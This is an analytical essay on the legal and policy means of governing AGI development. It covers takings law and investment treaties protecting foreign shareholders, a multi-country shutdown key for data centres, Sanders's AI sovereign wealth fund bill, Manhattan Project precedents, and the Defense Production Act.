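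Under the clause, the government can still take the company but must pay for it, usually at the market price on the day of the seizure. In the earlier example, a government that knew a breakthrough was coming could pay $145 for a share that would soon be worth $1,000. Shareholders who wanted influence over AGI would get no compensation for losing it.

Payment can also take a very long time. Bostrom uses the Black Hills of South Dakota to show that treaties are fragile. An 1868 treaty had guaranteed the land to the Sioux, but the United States seized it in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, most of it interest on the $17.1 million that the courts said the land was worth in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. The case supports Bostrom in one respect, since the Sioux finally won under the Takings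 Clause, but the United States still has the land.

A government can pass a rule that destroys much of a share's value without taking the share. Courts call this a regulatory taking if the rule goes too far. They normally consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. Owners rarely win these cases. When TikTok argued that the 2024 law was a taking, a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the law left ByteDance the option of selling. A law that gave foreigners a year to sell their AGI Corp shares would probably survive for the same reason, even if the deadline forced down the price.

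Taxes leave a larger gap in shareholders' protection, because courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a provision that would have raised rates on investors from countries whose taxes the US government considered unfair. Congress dropped the provision the next month after a deal with other rich countries. Congress could aim a similar tax at foreign owners of AGI companies. The bill to give the public half of each AI company raises the question of whether Congress can avoid the Takings Clause by collecting a tax in shares.

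### What a treaty adds

A later Congress could repeal a statutory promise never to do any of these things, because no Congress can limit its successors' legislative power. Within the United States, a later law can also override a treaty, because American courts apply whichever came last, as Bostrom explains. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent repeal by an ordinary vote, and that needs the approval of two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states.

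A treaty would still add protection, because Congress can't cancel the country's obligations to other states. If Congress passed a law that broke an investment treaty, American courts might have to uphold the law, but an international tribunal could order compensation. American investment treaties typically protect existing investments for ten years after either side ends the agreement, whereas repealing a statute can remove its protection immediately.

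Bilateral investment treaties usually forbid expropriation without prompt payment and let the investor take the host government to arbitration. The United States has about 40 of them, as well as trade agreements with similar chapters. They apply in both directions, so they protect some foreign shareholders in American companies. Investors from Poland, Turkey and Argentina are covered by treaties, and those from Singapore and South Korea by trade agreements. Investors from China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Norway, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates don't have this protection. Germany and Japan have older commercial treaties that require compensation, but only their governments can bring a case, at the International Court of Justice.

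The list leaves out many of the countries with the most money to invest, as well as China, the most important rival. The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but gave up about nine years later. The existing agreements also have a large exception for national security. If the United States invokes that exception in arbitration under its agreement with South Korea, the tribunal must accept it. A government that seized an AGI company would almost certainly cite national security, so a treaty that protected AGI shareholders would need a much narrower exception than the United States has usually accepted.

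### Lessons from oil companies

Bostrom suggests copying the methods that oil and mining companies use in countries with unstable governments. One of these is the stabilisation clause, a term in the company's contract with the host state. Some clauses freeze the law that applies to the project, while others let the law change but require the state to compensate the company.

Arbitrators have sometimes enforced these clauses strictly. In 1977 one ordered Libya to give two American oil companies their concessions back. But in 1982 a tribunal upheld Kuwait's nationalisation of the oil company Aminoil, because the contract's general promise of stability didn't clearly rule out nationalisation for 60 years, though it awarded the company about $180 million. A clause for AGI Corp would have to explicitly mention nationalisation, special taxes and forced sales.

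American law similarly leaves Congress free to change its policy, but the government may have to pay if it breaks an agreement. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to banks that took over failing savings institutions. Congress abolished this treatment in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government had to pay damages. The government has also paid electricity companies more than $10 billion for failing to collect nuclear waste as it had agreed.

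The United States could sign a contract to compensate AGI Corp's shareholders if it seized the company, perhaps at a price that reflected later profits. An agency would need Congress's permission to accept such an open-ended liability. The contract would also have to specify how to measure the loss. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no power to break a promise to repay government bonds in gold, but the bondholder got nothing extra because he hadn't proved any damage.

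Bostrom also suggests keeping assets abroad. If some data centres, patents and model weights were in other countries, an American seizure would capture less of the company, and the other governments could seize the assets in their territory in response. Holding companies alone are weak protection. The German chemical firm IG Farben held its American subsidiary through a Swiss company, but the United States seized the subsidiary in 1942 and sold it in 1965.

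Physical assets are more useful. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months. AGI Corp's foreign data centres might give other countries similar leverage. However, the United States could restrict exports of the best chips and models, and each new site would give spies another place to steal the weights.

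The regular public pledges that Bostrom proposes need no legal preparation. Investors couldn't sue over a broken pledge, but the pledges would make a seizure more embarrassing, especially if many voters also owned shares.

### A shutdown key for nine countries

Bostrom also proposes a protection that would work without courts. Several countries would each have a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would run only while they received enough valid messages. If the United States seized the company, the other countries could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but no single country could shut the company down alone.

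Suppose nine countries have keys, and any six of them may halt the data centres by withholding their messages, but five may not. If six countries withhold theirs, three messages arrive, so three must be too few to keep the computers running. If five withhold theirs, four arrive, and four must be enough, so the data centres must require at least four messages to run. In general, the required number is the number of countries, minus the number needed for a shutdown, plus one, which here is 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

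The same rule means that any four countries can keep the data centres running against the wishes of the other five. If four of the nine would support the United States whatever it did, the key would not protect anyone else. A government that fails to send its message also counts as voting to stop, so a cyberattack on six governments' systems could shut down the company, whether or not the attacker intended it. If the messages were monthly, a government that seized the data centres might have several weeks to use the AGI before the machines stopped. It would also have physical control of the machines, so engineers would have to build the check into the hardware in a way that would take a very long time to remove.

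Probably no American law was written to let foreign states hold such a key, although a company might try to create the key by contract. The contract could easily trigger a CFIUS review. The CFIUS regulations define control to include contractual arrangements and agreements to act together, and they specifically mention the power to close a company's facilities. Six countries with the power to stop AGI Corp's data centres would be hard to describe as passive investors. CFIUS could approve the plan with conditions, but a president could still use emergency powers over companies to order them to remove the key. The countries would need a statute or treaty that protected the key, and the same weaknesses would apply.

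Parts of the shutdown key have precedents. People from several countries hold credentials for the master key that secures the internet's address system, and at least three of them must go to an American facility to use it. However, they are private individuals, and their main job is to keep a service working. Around 1960, American missiles in Britain could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer both turned their keys. This gave the United States a veto over launches from British soil, but only of weapons it had supplied. Neither case is close to letting a group of foreign governments switch off a private American company, so the shutdown key scores 3 on the novelty scale.

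The other measures need less invention:

| Measure | Grade | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Large foreign stake | 1 | Obtain clearance from CFIUS |
| Purchase by an investor under sanctions | 1 | Obtain a Treasury licence |
| Foreign owners in a company with classified work | 1 | Reach an agreement with the Defense Department |
| Country cap in a new company | 0 | Put it in the charter before listing |
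| Country cap by law | 2 | Pass a statute |
| Compensation under the Takings Clause | 0 | Sue after the seizure |
| Protection for investors from more countries | 2 | Conclude new investment treaties |
| Federal stabilisation contract | 2 | Pass a statute that authorises it |
| Assets abroad | 0 or 1 | Build or move them, with an export licence if necessary |
| Public pledges | 0 | Make them |
| Multi-country shutdown key | 3 | Create and protect a new kind of foreign veto |

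AISafety.info's "Medium" rating for new law makes more sense for protecting foreign shareholders than it did for the company itself. AGI Corp could start operating with only the measures graded 0 and 1, but its Chinese shareholders would then depend largely on the Takings Clause and American goodwill.

### Can the United States promise restraint?

When Bostrom's paper appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that because of President Trump the United States "cannot credibly guarantee anything at all", which would make the plan unacceptable to foreign governments. *AI #132 Part 2*, a 2025 post by thezvi, makes the same criticism at more length, arguing that the model assumes the rule of law and a normal economy, and that the US government's treatment of Intel shows how suddenly it can break norms and take property.

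Intel is a less clear example than the post implies. In August 2025 the US government received nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker in return for about $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already provided for grants to the company. Intel agreed to the deal, so it wasn't legally an expropriation. But the president had publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation two weeks earlier, so foreign investors could reasonably wonder how free the company was to refuse.

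Bostrom replied that the reader was overstating the problem. He said international investors still wanted American assets, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds, though it had risen since 2020, was not very high by historical standards. He argued that if foreigners had lost faith in the US government's other commitments but still trusted American property law, this would support his preference for shares over treaties. Another reader answered that he owned American assets without any faith in the country. He expected a crash in the United States to hurt everyone else too, so he saw little point in investing elsewhere.

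Bostrom's evidence has become weaker since then. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that investors no longer trust the government to raise taxes when it faces a spending shock, so bondholders now bear the risk. Axios' *Treasury bonds are becoming less special* (2026) reports his finding that investors no longer pay the premium they once paid for American government bonds over comparable investments, and that more foreign institutions are moving away from dollar assets. Many of the remaining buyers just want the interest rate.

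This doesn't show that investors expect the government to seize companies, because Lustig is writing about public debt, and investors could worry about that while trusting American courts to protect shares. But strong demand for bonds wasn't very good evidence that AGI shares would be safe either. A bondholder can accept more risk for a higher interest rate, and can usually sell when trouble starts. A rival government that had given up its own AGI project in return for shares in AGI Corp would have much more to lose from a seizure, and selling the shares wouldn't recover the lost years.

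## A bill to give the public half of each AI company

A tax could take half of AGI Corp from its shareholders without paying them. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for such a tax, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on 18 June 2026. Large AI companies would have to give half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. A federal commission would vote with the shares, and the public would receive some of the fund's money.

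People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, lists his three main reasons. AI companies trained their models on other people's work and owe something for it. Voting shares would let the government steer the companies' decisions. The public would also get the gains from ownership, as dividends or as money for the welfare state.

### Who would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI: large data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and robots that use AI to work at least partly on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would owe the tax, as would Nvidia and a large maker of warehouse robots. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company could lose money every year and still have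 to pay.

The definition isn't limited to American companies. Read literally, it covers Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But another clause stops American AI companies from escaping the tax by moving abroad, and that clause would be unnecessary if foreign companies owed the tax anyway. The Treasury would have to decide by regulation whether they owe it.

### Paying in new shares

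A company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of each class. It couldn't pay in cash or hand over existing shares instead. Reaching half means issuing as many new shares as already exist, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Existing shareholders would keep the same number of shares but own half as much of the company.

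The tax would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, including to its employees. If it sold 10 shares to investors, it would have to issue another 10 to the fund.

Keeping the fund's share at half would make raising money very expensive. Suppose a company is worth $200 after the first transfer, so the fund's half is worth $100. The company then sells $10 of new shares to pay for computers, which makes it worth $210 and the fund's half worth $105. The fund paid nothing, so its extra $5 came from the earlier private shareholders. On Anthropic's $81 billion public offering, the same rule would have moved about $40 billion to the fund.

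R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. The bill could plausibly deter innovation by making it more expensive for companies to raise money. Sanders might not object to that, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the tax would slow only the companies subject to it.

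Buybacks could raise the government's stake above 50 per cent, although the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes it as permanently fixed at that level. If the company with 200 shares bought back 20 from private investors, the fund would hold 100 of the remaining 180, or about 56 per cent. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's stake to at least 60 per cent, which would take at least 150 new shares in total for every 100 old ones.

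All this would apply regardless of the company's charter. Elon Musk's 83.8 per cent of the votes in SpaceX would fall to 41.9 per cent. Anthropic would have to issue a second copy of the class F share that gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so the founders would presumably keep about 25 per cent. It would also have to issue a second copy of the class T share, whose holder chooses most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Treasury would then hold one each and could block each other's candidates.

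### Ninety days to break up

The Federal Trade Commission would separate each AI company from all other business within 90 days. The bill would bar an AI company from running, lending to or owning part of a non-AI business, and from sharing directors with one. The tax would then apply only to the AI company, so the public wouldn't own half of SpaceX's rocket business.

Congress has forced companies to split before. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 gave banks a year to leave most of the securities business. But 90 days is very short for a split. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, agreed to break itself up in January 1982 and took until January 1984 to do it. Alphabet would also have to decide whether a search engine that answers questions with its Gemini models is an AI business.

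For OpenAI, the ban on sharing directors might be an improvement, because the people who sit on the boards of both the company and its foundation would have to choose one.

### Who would control the public's half

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let President Trump remove members of independent agencies with similar protection while lawsuits over the removals continued.

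The bill's drafting is careless in places. It bans commissioners from sitting on AI companies' boards but also requires an annual report on what each commissioner does on those boards.

The commission would choose representatives to serve as directors of each company and would have to elect as many as its votes allowed. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a commission that blocks harmful decisions and pushes for helpful ones. Half the votes would usually give it much more power than that. In most listed American companies, shareholders vote separately on each seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. Private shareholders could match the fund only if they all voted for the same candidates. The commission could therefore choose the whole board of an ordinary company, though not always of one with special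 share classes.

The representatives would have five goals, none of which is profit: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their interests. The bill would let the representatives pursue the five goals even against shareholders' interests, and nobody could challenge a board decision on the ground that it advanced those goals. The bill would also override the balancing duty in Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, so even a shareholder with the $2 million of stock needed to sue over that duty couldn't challenge such a decision on that basis.

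The American Action Forum, a think tank, objects that government directors with identical goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law from 1914, generally bars one person from being a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. To prevent this, the bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

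If someone did enforce the ban, it might defeat one of Sanders's own aims. A commission that made OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pause training together would arguably be coordinating their competitive conduct. The commission could probably still slow one company down, but the other two would then take the lead.

### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,023 for each of roughly 342 million people.

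The $7 trillion is harder to check because the office doesn't explain its method. Issuing shares doesn't make a company more valuable, so a fund worth $7 trillion would require AI companies worth $14 trillion. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* puts the value of half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The bill covers many more than seven companies, including chipmakers, which probably explains some of the difference. The total would also depend on how much of Alphabet's or Microsoft's value went to the AI business when they split.

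| Value of the fund | Value of the companies | Payout at 5% | Per person at 5% | Per person at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $14 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 | $205 |
| $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion | $125 billion | $365 | $73 |

Finding the cash would be a bigger problem. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to pass a law to spend it, and could choose health care or housing over direct payments. The fund couldn't be forced to sell shares to cover the payout, so unless the commission chose to sell some, the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Large American companies paid dividends of little more than 1 per cent of their market value in 2025, and young, fast-growing ones often pay none.

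The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends. But private shareholders would receive half of them, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports a projection that all AI-related investment in the United States will total close to $600 billion in 2026. The companies would have difficulty paying for both the dividends and this investment.

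### Old parts and new ones

Most of the bill follows precedent. It adds a chapter to the tax code and a trust fund to the Treasury, and extends an existing rule against moving a company abroad to avoid tax. There is also precedent for government directors, since the president appointed some of the Union Pacific railroad's directors in the 1860s.

Sanders's model for the payments is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which paid every eligible Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. That fund gets its money from oil on state-owned land and invests it in a wide range of assets. It doesn't take shares from the oil companies or run them. The bill tries to justify taking shares from AI companies by declaring AI "a public resource" because it derives from humanity's collective intelligence. By that reasoning the money should go to people everywhere, but only Americans would receive it, and foreign shareholders would lose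 half their stake without compensation.

Sweden came close to adopting a tax paid in new shares. In 1976 the economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue shares worth 20 per cent of their annual profits to funds under trade-union control. In 1983 parliament instead passed a law that taxed companies in cash and used the money to buy shares. A later government abolished the funds.

The protection for directors has a partial precedent. In 2008 Congress let a federal agency take over two failing mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency could put the public's interests above the companies'. Unlike that law, this bill would apply to successful companies, and indefinitely.

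| Part of the bill | Grade | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund that pays dividends | 2 | Alaska Permanent Fund |
| Independent commission | 2 | Other federal agencies |
| Rule against moving abroad | 2 | Existing tax code |
| Forced separation | 2 | Glass–Steagall Act |
| Government directors | 2 | Union Pacific |
| Tax paid only in new shares | 3 | Meidner's plan, which never became law |
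| Override of directors' duties | 3 | Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |

### Tax or taking?

The government must compensate owners when it takes their property, but not when it taxes them. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that Sanders's plan is a taking. He wrote before the bill's text came out, but the final version still offers shareholders no compensation.

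In an article for the LPE Project, the academics whose proposal Sanders adopted defend it as an ordinary excise (a tax on an activity) that companies happen to pay in kind. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that upheld, as a tax, a Maryland law requiring oyster packers to give the state 10 per cent of their empty shells or the equivalent in money. In 1916 the Court had ruled that the Fifth Amendment doesn't restrict taxation unless a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it is really confiscation.

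Critics have a good precedent in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to support raisin prices had required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, including 47 per cent in one year, and the Court held that this was a taking. However, the government hadn't called the programme a tax, and growers had to give up raisins they already owned, whereas nobody would surrender an existing share under the bill. A cash tax of the same value would take just as much money from shareholders, but it wouldn't reduce their control.

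Calling the charge an excise also matters because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and since 1895 the Supreme Court has treated taxes on owning property as direct. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes. In 1911 the Court accepted a tax on doing business as a corporation, which supports Sanders, but that tax was 1 per cent of income. A charge of half the company looks more like a tax on property. If the courts treated it as one, Vermont would have to supply about 0.2 per cent of the total, whether or not it had any AI companies.

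The Congressional Research Service takes no position on the bill's constitutionality, noting only that companies or shareholders "may challenge" it. No court has ruled on anything very similar. The bill would be easier to defend if companies could pay in cash, as Maryland's oyster packers could, or if the fund's shares had no votes. As written, it would give the government control of an industry, which is unusual for a tax. If a court found a taking, the Treasury would owe roughly the market value of the shares.

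### Stakes the government already owns

The government already owns shares in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the deals total around $30 billion, and analysts say many have "untested legal authority".

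The largest is the Intel stake, paid for with grant money that came mainly from the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law to support American chipmaking. By October 2026 the shares were worth about $41 billion, more than four times their cost. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has far less control than Sanders's commission would.

The golden share in US Steel gives the government more control but no profits. The president can appoint one director and veto decisions such as closing certain plants. The government got the share through a CFIUS review, so it couldn't demand one from Anthropic unless a foreign investor triggered a review. But if a foreign government sought 20 per cent of AGI Corp, Washington could ask for a golden share as a condition of approval.

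Both deals score 1 on the novelty scale, because officials used existing powers and the companies agreed. The Intel deal may still fail in court. Plaintiffs argue that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. A House bill would provide a legal framework for such investments. Congress did authorise the 2008 rescues, which left the government with about 60 per cent of General Motors, but the government had sold those shares by the end of 2013.

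In early June 2026, President Trump also said the government might take stakes in AI developers, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks warned against the idea, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. By July the White House had published no details. In November Trump said he would have "loved" to own part of Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

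The Cato Institute (2026) blames Trump's deals for making Sanders's bill easier to propose. That is probably right politically, but the deals don't help much with the constitutional question, because Intel received money for its shares and the AI companies would receive nothing for theirs under Sanders's bill.

### What the companies have offered

The bill lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund. Both have suggested one, but the passages the bill quotes don't mention a compulsory transfer or a 50 per cent stake.

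OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $183 for each American. Paying out 5 per cent of that value each year would give each American around $9 a year. On the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast, Sebastian Mallaby suspected a commercial motive, because investors might expect a company partly owned by the government to win more government contracts.

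A gift of shares would avoid the takings problem. The Treasury can already accept donated shares on condition that it sells them to reduce the national debt, but a fund that kept the shares and paid the public would need a new statute like Alaska's. This option therefore rates a 2 on the novelty scale.

Anthropic chose a plan that needs no law. In October 2026 it promised 5 per cent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Those shares would be worth about $65 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people. But it would be part of Anthropic, and the company hadn't yet explained who would run it or choose the recipients.

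### Prospects in the new Congress

In June, Roll Call (2026) judged S. 4825 unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and they and their allies will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

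He would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the Senate practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. A special budget procedure allows a simple majority to pass taxes, but it excludes measures that affect the budget only incidentally, so he would probably have to drop the forced separation and the protection for directors. Trump could also veto what remained, and the Democrats are well short of the votes to override him.

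Democrats may turn first to the stakes the government already holds. Some have already asked for documents about its mining investments. Tad DeHaven, the Cato Institute analyst who spoke to CBS News, expects the new Congress to investigate the stakes in 2027.

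## A national AGI project: wartime powers, the Atomic Energy Act and today's statutes

Sanders's bill would make the government half-owner of the AI companies, while a national project would put it in charge of developing AGI. The Manhattan Project, the usual model for such a project, produced a bomb in about three years under general wartime powers, without a law of its own. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after the first bombs fell.

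### The powers of 1942

In June 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order, and it paid for much of the early research on the atomic bomb. A year later he approved a plan for the Army to build the factories for it. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command in September.

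Congress had already passed the laws the Manhattan Project needed. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let agencies sign contracts without following the usual competitive bidding rules. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the Army occupy land before a court had settled the price. In February 1943, a federal judge used it to give the Army possession of the Hanford site.

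Groves also needed scarce materials. Within days of taking command, he obtained a letter from the War Production Board that let him give his orders the highest priority rating, AAA. By his own account, he got the letter by threatening to tell Roosevelt that the project would have to stop because the board wouldn't cooperate.

The money came first from emergency funds that Congress had given the president, and later from the Army's budget under headings such as "Expediting Production". The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that they learned little about it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about the project's factories but agreed not to investigate them. He learned the full story only after he became president in April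 1945.

Almost everything in the Manhattan Project scores 0 or 1 on the novelty scale. AISafety.info's table lists the setup time for such a project as "years", but the original had a commander and top priority about three months after Roosevelt approved the Army's plan. It could start so quickly because Congress had already granted the powers in response to the war.

### What Congress added, and what it gave back

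Congress began work on a permanent law in October 1945. Many scientists opposed the first bill because it gave the military too much influence. Truman signed a different one, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, and a civilian commission took over from the Army the following January. Eight years later Congress replaced the Act with a new one that let private companies into the industry:

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
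|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The government owned all of it | Companies could use it under licence, but the government kept ownership until a further law in 1964 |
| Reactors and factories | Government monopoly, apart from small research facilities | Companies could own licensed reactors |
| Atomic information | Secret from creation | Still secret from creation, but companies could get permits to see some of it |
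| Patents | None for weapons or for making fissile material | Allowed for civilian uses, with compulsory licensing for some inventions |
| Exchange with allies | Almost none | Allowed under formal agreements |
| Control | Five civilian commissioners and a joint committee of Congress | The same |

The secrecy rule was the most original part of the 1946 Act. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the commission decided to release it. The rule applied no matter who produced the information, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without government money, would have had no right to publish it. The most serious violations carried the death penalty.

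The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share the work, and British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know of the agreement when they voted. An ally that joined an American AGI project because of a president's promise would run the same risk of Congress later ending the cooperation.

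The ban on private work did little harm to existing businesses in 1946, because the government had paid for nearly the whole industry. Private investors have funded most AGI development, so under a similar law today the government would close or take over some of the most valuable companies in the world and owe their shareholders compensation.

Congress decided who should control the atomic bomb in 1946, a year after it was ready and four years after the project began. The Army kept running the project under its wartime authority for a year and a half after the war. This did no great damage, since building more bombs was slow and no other country had any. If AGI improved as quickly as some researchers expect, whoever held it first might already have made the important decisions by the time a commission was set up a year later.

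### What a president could order now

The modern equivalent of Groves's AAA letter is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts for materials and services, and fulfil them before other orders, when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A president could use it to make Nvidia supply chips to a government laboratory before its other customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), to divert a scarce material from civilian buyers, the president would have to find that it was essential to national defence and that the government couldn't otherwise get enough without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market.

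As of late November 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force until 11 December. Congress extended it past its 30 September expiry date in a stopgap budget law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Act has lapsed before, for ten months in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A few provisions are permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains, but the priority power would expire.

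A bill to extend the Act until 2031 would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. This condition would limit the president only modestly, because he can declare a national emergency himself and dozens are already in force.

The 1950 Act originally also gave the government powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, but Congress let them expire in 1953. Bostrom says the government could impose price controls under the Act in extreme cases, but it would now need Congress's permission.

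The government can also use eminent domain, the power to buy property from an owner who doesn't want to sell. This is routine for land. An agency with the authority and the money deposits its estimate of the price with a court and becomes the owner immediately. The two sides argue about the price afterwards. A president could get sites for data centres this way. But a statute has to authorise the purchase, and no general statute covers a company's shares or model weights. A separate law lets the government use patented inventions without permission if it pays for them later, but AI companies protect their weights as trade secrets, which that law doesn't cover.

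In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in June that he had no power to do so. Congress had passed two laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, and he hadn't met the conditions of either. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes but decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he defies its wishes.

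One of the two laws, the requisition power, expired in 1953. The other, part of the law on military conscription, still lets the president take over a company's plant if it refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials. However, Congress must have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit that description well, and a court might not consider it an article or a material. Another old law lets the government seize some factories in wartime or when war is imminent.

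The steel companies got their mills back as soon as they won. An AI company might win a similar case too late to protect its model weights, because officials could copy them while the judges were deliberating. A court could order the government to delete its copies, but it couldn't erase what government engineers had learned from them.

The government's powers to impose secrecy are weaker still. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention if a defence agency considers disclosure dangerous, and more than 6,000 such orders are in effect. But the orders cover only inventions in patent applications, so a company can avoid them by not applying for a patent. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. An official could therefore classify research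 that OpenAI did under a Pentagon contract, but not research funded by its investors. Export controls can stop a company from sharing unpublished technology with foreigners, including foreign staff in the United States, but not with Americans.

Buying is much easier, because the Pentagon can sign agreements for prototypes without most of the normal procurement rules. A 1958 law based on the First War Powers Act also lets agencies change contracts and protect contractors from unusual risks during a national emergency. A willing company could work for the government on terms much like DuPont's.

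### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic willingly took a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but it didn't allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, or else to label it a supply-chain risk. As Anthropic pointed out, these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

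Hegseth chose the label instead, so the DPA was never tested against Anthropic. The regulations on priority orders let a company refuse to supply an item it doesn't normally sell, or to deal with a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without usage restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted the same product, and that acceptable-use rules aren't the kind of terms the regulations protect.

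The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic rested on two statutes, and the company challenged them in different courts. One statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a federal judge in California permanently blocked that designation, after finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

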